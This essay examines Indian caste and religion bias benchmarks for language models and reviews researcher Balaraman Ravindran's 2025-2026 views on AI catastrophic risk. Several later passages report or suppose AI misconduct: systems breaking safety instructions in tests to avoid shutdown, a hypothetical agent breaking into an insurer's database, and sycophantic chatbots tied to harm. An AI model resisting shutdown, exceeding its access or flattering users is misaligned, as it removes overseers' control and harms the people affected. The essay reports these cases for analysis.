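The dataset contains 2,575 sentences on caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, of which 1,390 express a stereotype and 1,185 express the opposite. GPT-4o and two other language models wrote variations on sentences from an older dataset, IndiBias. Language experts and social scientists then checked these variations and removed the bad ones.

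These sentences are hard for software to sort because a stereotype and its opposite can share almost every word. An encoder is a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An ordinary encoder produces nearly identical lists for "the Brahmin family lived in a mansion" and "the Dalit family lived in a mansion". Santhosh and colleagues therefore trained an encoder on their dataset to produce more similar lists for stereotypes about the same situation, and less similar lists for a stereotype and its opposite.

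They then gave language models sentences with a blank, such as "[blank] family lived in a luxurious mansion", and told them to fill it with a word about caste. The encoder compared each completed sentence with a known stereotype and anti-stereotype for that situation, and labelled it as whichever was closer. They ran each model five times and used the majority result.

If *p* is the share of completions that count as stereotypical, then:

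bias score = 100 × (|0.5 − *p*| + |0.5 − (1 − *p*)|)

The score is 0 when stereotypes and their opposites are equally common, and 100 when a model produces only one kind. Three-quarters of the completions about disability by Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini were stereotypical, so its score on disability is 100 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 50. A model would also score 50 if three-quarters of its completions were the opposite of the stereotype.

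Santhosh and colleagues tested seven small open models, with between one and nine billion parameters each. The last two rows of this table are derived from the shares reported in the paper, as explained below, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
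| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 8B) | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 |
| *Likely number of test sentences* | 48 | 81 | 24 | 197 | 108 |
| *Average score of a neutral model* | 11 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 8 |

The paper's text gives Phi-3.5 mini a score of 35.1 on disability and Gemma 3 1B a score of 17.1 on caste, but its table lists 50 and 5.3. The table is probably right, because a second measure of bias in the appendix is consistent with it. The figures in the text may come from an earlier run.

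The 2,575 sentences trained the encoder, but the fill-in-the-blank sentences came from IndiBias and were far fewer. For disability, six of the seven shares are exact multiples of 1/24, which suggests there were 24 sentences. The seventh share, 0.636, equals 14/22, which would fit if DeepSeek's model gave no usable answer to two of them. A model with no preference would rarely split 24 sentences exactly in half, so it would score about 16 on average, nearly the same as Gemma 2 9B. It would score 50 or more about 2% of the time, so one such score in a table of 35 could easily be due to chance.

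This changes which findings seem well supported. Santhosh and colleagues emphasise disability, where the scores are highest but the test is smallest. The gender results are more convincing because Gemma 2 9B gave stereotypical answers to about 135 of 197 sentences, which is very unlikely to be chance. The religion scores are no higher than a neutral model's would be. For caste, a neutral model would score 25 or more about one time in nine, so no single score is strong evidence of bias. All seven models favour the stereotype, which is better evidence than any one score, though they all answered the same questions and the encoder may itself be biased in one direction.

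Gemma 3 1B's low scores also need careful interpretation, because Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. The fractions suggest that this one gave no usable answer for about a fifth of the sentences on those topics. Refusing is fine in a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a system that forces it to answer.

It is also unclear what counts as neutral. One stereotype about socioeconomic status is that a construction worker's family lives in a slum. A model that writes this more often than the opposite may only have learned that construction workers are poor, but to get a perfect score of 0 it would have to put these families in comfortable homes half the time. The 50% target makes more sense for a sentence about an arrogant professor's caste, where there is no such fact to learn.

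All of this testing was evidently in English. The prompts are in English, and co-author Gokul Krishnan's project page is titled *Stereotype Detection in the Indian Context (English)*. IndiCASA addresses the column's point about Indian stereotypes but not its points about language. On the same day, CeRAI launched a separate tool for evaluating chatbots, with more than 400 test cases across several Indian languages.

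### Larger and newer tests of bias

AI4Bharat at IIT Madras had released a bigger benchmark in June 2025, without Ravindran's involvement. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced INDIC-BIAS, which covers 85 groups (24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional identities and 19 tribes). GPT-4o wrote most of its roughly 20,000 scenario templates from a list of topics that sociologists had helped draw up, and people checked the templates.

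The benchmark is closer than IndiCASA to the decisions Ravindran worries about. In one task, the model is given two versions of an event, such as a Hindu or a Muslim man picking a tourist's pocket, and has to choose the more plausible one. In another, it reads about an ambiguous situation, such as two finalists for a scholarship, and has to say who is more likely to win. In the third, the model gives advice to people from different groups, and a second model judges whether some groups get better answers.

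The 14 models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both leading models of 2024. When a scenario involved crime, the models chose Dalits in nearly 70% of match-ups with other castes, and Brahmins in under 35%. They linked Dalits to stereotypes of lowly work about 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for Brahmins.

Nawale and colleagues also report that models reinforced stereotypes in over half of all cases, compared with a chance level of 33%. That baseline assumes a guessing model would refuse as often as it would pick each group. A model that never refused would reinforce stereotypes 50% of the time by choosing at random, so the overall average is much less informative than the difference between Dalits and Brahmins.

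Few people would ask a chatbot which of two castes is more likely to steal, and part of the measured bias depends on forcing a choice. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option, every model they tested refused more often. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. In the plausibility task, GPT-4o refused 90% of the negative caste scenarios, while GPT-4o mini refused fewer than 1%. An office that switched to GPT-4o mini to save money could lose a safeguard without noticing.

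Evidence from 2026 is more limited. *Sima AIunty* (2026) audited GPT, Gemini and Llama models as matchmakers, asking them to rate possible marriage partners for someone whose caste the prompt stated. The models preferred partners of the same caste and rated Dalits much lower. The prompt described a person from a traditional family, so the models may just have been imitating such a person's views, as the paper acknowledges. However, ratings still differed by caste after the researchers told the models to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints.

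Seth, Choudhury and colleagues also found, in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), that repeated prompting did little to correct how models represent castes and religions. The models' output was probably more skewed than their training data. Collecting more Indian data, the column's main remedy, may therefore not be enough to make models fair.

Published tests of caste bias in the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. The newest models may be much less biased than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, or they may only refuse more often, and tests of those older models do not show which.

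*Lost in Translation* (2026) warns that a lower bias score in another language does not show that a model is fairer in that language. Translation can blur the contrast that a question depends on, so that the question no longer tests for bias. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check 2,497 translated items for this problem. They also wrote 21 new items on caste, tribe and labour migration, but a native speaker had checked only the Hindi versions.

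## How he ranks these harms against catastrophic risk, 2025 to 2026

Ravindran has never published a ranking of measurable harms, such as caste bias or a model's mistakes in Tamil, against the risk of human extinction, which nobody can measure in the same way. But he has compared them in interviews, mainly with the news site Rediff and the think-tank Carnegie India. Between December 2025 and September 2026 he consistently played down extinction and worried more about people relying on AI that isn't ready.

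### December 2025: a forecast about the frontier

In an interview with Warrier (2025), *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*, Ravindran predicted that the hype about superintelligence would slow down because developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would not be able to live up to it. He doubted that current methods were the best way to reach superintelligence, or that one super-intelligent model would create much value. He estimated that AI already had 95% of the capability needed to help every student in India, and that the remaining work was engineering and "last-mile connectivity".

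Later evidence counts against the forecast. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel that includes Ravindran, cites a study finding that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing about three- to eightfold a year. If this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

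Ravindran could still be right about superintelligence, since nobody has built one. But the panel describes recent progress as rapid and in some areas accelerating, which makes a general failure to deliver look less likely. His other claim in the interview, that AI improves very unevenly, has held up better. The study covers only certain software tasks, and the panel still lists reliability, complex projects and performance across languages among AI's weaknesses.

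When Warrier also asked about losing control of AI, Ravindran said that people still had control and could decide whether to give it away. He said nobody would let an automated system decide whether to press the nuclear button, and that giving such a system full power risks catastrophe, more so if the system is AI. He therefore accepts that a catastrophe is possible, but treats it as a risk people would have to choose to take.

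He said software companies would no longer hire 400,000 to 500,000 computer science graduates. He expected many small companies to appear. He was most worried about workers in their forties, who would have to retrain.

### The Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 followed earlier summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Ravindran chaired its working group on Safe and Trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In a podcast with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, he said that only countries and international organisations took part in the group.

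The group produced two main things. The first is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, testing protocols and advice for organisations that want to use AI but have little money or data. For example, a health ministry could use it to find a way to test a chatbot before giving it to nurses. In June the Commons had no budget to develop new tests, so it could only gather existing ones and make them easier to find. Ravindran hoped it would reveal gaps for researchers to fill.

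The other product was a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including computing power, training and regulation. Each country decides what to do about them, so endorsing the note commits it to very little. Ravindran said that almost none of the countries would have supported a prescriptive text.

Some of the press thought the summit had replaced safety with access and development. Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This doesn't answer the criticism, because the figure includes events on access, one of the subjects said to have pushed safety aside. He also pointed to the Frontier AI Commitments, in which developers promised to measure and report how people use their models, though two companies declined to sign.

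### June 2026: the Carnegie interview

Ravindran said on the podcast that existential risk was a fine topic for countries that do not rely on AI for their most basic services. In the Global South, he said, AI could improve healthcare, education and government, so it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". Carnegie India's transcript is machine-made and may contain errors, but his main points are clear.

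He did count job displacement as part of safety, because AI that takes over most of the work in a role has to act independently, and he didn't think it was ready to. He was not sure it would be in his lifetime. On this view, replacing a benefits officer with software endangers the claimants as well as the officer's income. The trend in software tasks makes his doubt look too cautious, at least for programming, but the risk to claimants depends on how reliable a system is when a company or government installs it.

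When Singh asked which risk people still neglected, Ravindran named emotional dependence on AI, which he had called "very scary" in December, along with AI-related psychosis. He described a study in which people who had been rude to someone on social media were less likely to apologise after discussing it with an AI model, because the model took their side. He did not know what this would do to children or to society, and wanted researchers to find out.

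In its report the following month, the United Nations panel linked sycophantic AI (which agrees with users whether or not they are right) to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This supports his concern, though individual cases do not show how common such harm is.

The interview also covered models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves. Ravindran called this alarming "if we are complacent", but not catastrophic. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and he expected such checks to become a routine part of testing software. This is plausible for new code, but old systems in hospitals and state offices are harder to protect because somebody has to install each fix. India would also depend on foreign models to find the flaws.

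That dependence worried him too, and he admitted that he had no good answer. Two countries control the most capable models, and he thought India should try to become the third instead of only negotiating for access. India could use its large market as leverage, but it would have to deal with governments, because companies may not be free to decide who gets their models.

He had apparently gone further in the Indian Express that month. According to Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), a summary for exam candidates, he argued that countries without the capacity to regulate AI could become "digital colonies", and that a global set of minimum rules would protect them. He also compared AI with biological and chemical weapons, which treaties govern, and suggested that misuse of AI to make such weapons might need international frameworks. This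 second-hand account suggests that he takes some catastrophic risks seriously enough to consider treaties.

### September 2026: the Rediff interviews

By September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI development to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Rediff asked Ravindran about this in a two-part interview. In the first part, *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), he said there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because people would have to make many decisions along the way.

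In the second part, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), Ravindran said his biggest fear was "that humans are going to rush to deploy it before AI is ready". This is the closest he has come to naming a top risk. According to Rediff's list of key points, he also accused the West of scaring others away from AI to protect its own superiority. But he was also unenthusiastic about the race to superintelligence, and asked what economic value it would have.

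### What the figure of 0.0001 per cent would mean

Ravindran evidently used 0.0001% to mean "tiny" and did not offer it as an estimate. Taking it literally is still useful, because it shows how much of the disagreement is about probability. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction times 8 billion:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
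|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |

Suppose that a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth but would lead to 100,000 deaths by delaying AI health services. The measure would save as many lives as it lost if the risk were 0.0125%. At Ravindran's figure, the delay would cause far more deaths than it prevented, while at 1% it would save 80 times as many lives as it lost. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent would accept the delay at a much lower risk.

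Many researchers put the risk far above 0.0001%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Losing power need not kill anyone, so the last row of the table overstates the deaths their answers imply. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects over decades, but a figure 100,000 times lower than theirs still needs an argument to support it.

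Elsewhere in the Carnegie interview, Ravindran compared the new hacking abilities of AI models to "black swan events", which people fail to anticipate however much they plan. If experts didn't foresee those abilities, they can hardly be sure that the chance of something much worse is below one in a million.

### Basic services and the cost of delay

His strongest reason for not starting with extinction is that poor countries have more to gain from AI, so they lose more if fear holds it back. The United Nations panel gives this some support, reporting that health workers in places with few resources already use AI tools in local languages to provide better care, and that adoption in the Global South lags far behind that in the North.

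However, Amodei was calling for slower development of frontier models, which would not stop a clinic in Tamil Nadu from using a model that already exists. If Ravindran is right that 95% of the capability to help every student is already here, India would lose little in education from a pause in frontier development. Researchers at CeRAI and his department took a similar position in November 2026, when they published a white paper proposing smaller, specialised, multilingual systems for India's public needs, as Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026) reports. The white paper is the institutions' work, not a statement by Ravindran.

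So this is a good argument against rules that would make it hard to deploy ordinary AI in schools and clinics, and against frightening ministers out of using it, but a weak one against restricting the most powerful models. Deploying AI quickly can also do harm, as it did to the families in Telangana who lost their food cards. Ravindran's fear of premature deployment shows that he knows this.

### Human decisions on the way to a catastrophe

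An outcome is less likely if it depends on a long series of decisions, provided the decisions are independent. If twenty people each have an even chance of choosing wrongly, the chance that they all do is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. But the same pressure may act on all twenty, such as the rush to deploy that Ravindran fears most. If each of them is afraid of falling behind a rival, the chance that they all choose wrongly could be close to the chance that any given one of them does.

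The number of decisions also depends on the scenario. The Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (The New Indian Express, 2026) divides the common doomsday scenarios into those in which a self-improving superintelligence comes to control people and those in which people use AI to do the damage. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen has already decided to kill, so the remaining safeguards are the technical difficulty and whatever others do to stop the attack. People worry that a superintelligence would act without waiting for anyone's decision.

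In laboratory tests, some of today's weaker systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The United Nations panel says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The panel's members, including Ravindran, broadly agree with its report but need not endorse every point. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, as saying at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The lack of a guarantee does not show how likely such harm is, and the risk could be quite low, but it means people cannot assume they will always be able to decide what happens next.

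The same kind of failure could harm a public service without threatening anyone's survival. Suppose a company told an AI agent to collect health statistics, and the agent broke into a public insurer's database to get them. Although people would have decided to build and run the agent, nobody would have decided that it should break in, and officials could not respond until they found out.

Ravindran could fairly describe such a case as deploying AI before it is ready, and it would also be a failure to control an advanced system. Work on keeping agents under control would therefore help protect patients, whatever the risk of extinction.

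### Commercial motives

According to Rediff's key points, Ravindran believes the West spreads the frightening story about AI because "they want to control a moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. In June he had been friendlier to the companies, saying they were "not the big bad wolf" and had supported the Trusted AI Commons.

Western critics have made similar accusations. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Alexander replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Most of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey were academics without company ties.

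Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also doesn't fit Ravindran's theory well. He resigned from Google in 2023 and has warned about the dangers of AI since. Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he accused many people in big companies, though not Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of "downplaying the risk publicly". If Hinton is right, the companies have done more to reassure the public than to scare it.

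Commentators have raised this worry in India too. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) wrote in September, in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, that Amodei, Altman and Musk might have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In October, the Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence (ahimsa means non-violence).

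Ravindran's argument is stronger on the effects of the warnings. Safety can be a reason, or an excuse, for keeping the best models from foreigners, and India has little say in who gets access. A treaty that froze today's capabilities could also leave the two leading countries permanently ahead. These are good reasons for India to want a part in writing the rules. They don't show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a true warning.

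### Studying societal harms at the same time

In the Carnegie interview, Ravindran imagined someone objecting that emotional dependence was a "downstream" problem, less urgent than extinction or chemical and biological risks. He answered that there were enough people to study everything, and that work on societal risks should not wait until somebody had dealt with existential risk.

This is his most convincing argument. A psychologist who studies children's attachment to chatbots would probably not otherwise be working on biological weapons. Society also took years to understand the effects of social media, a comparison Ravindran himself made, and by then the habits were hard to change. It is less clear that there is enough money and political attention for everything. Ravindran implied that there is not when he objected to putting existential risk at the top of a summit's agenda, and the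 Trusted AI Commons has no development budget.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the new one mostly leaves to others, including the UN panel. The 2026 report still has chapters on the criminal use of AI-generated content, on jobs and on threats to human autonomy, so it does not put off societal harm until later.

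Ravindran is listed as an author and has been India's representative on the report's expert panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily represent its members' views. He told Singh that he disagreed with many things in the current edition, without saying which, and recommended the previous one. Given his own research, he may well have meant the decision to drop bias, but this is a guess.

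Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma bears on how Ravindran thinks experts should talk about catastrophe. He told Warrier that the UN panel's goal was to report what the evidence shows and "not make any hypothesis". A few days earlier, AFP had reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) that the panel was warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

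His rule suits harms that have happened often enough to count, such as wrongly cancelled food cards. It works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because preparing for one requires reasoning from hypotheses and partial evidence. It would also be too strict for emotional dependence, which Ravindran himself wants researchers to start studying before anyone knows how large the harm will be.
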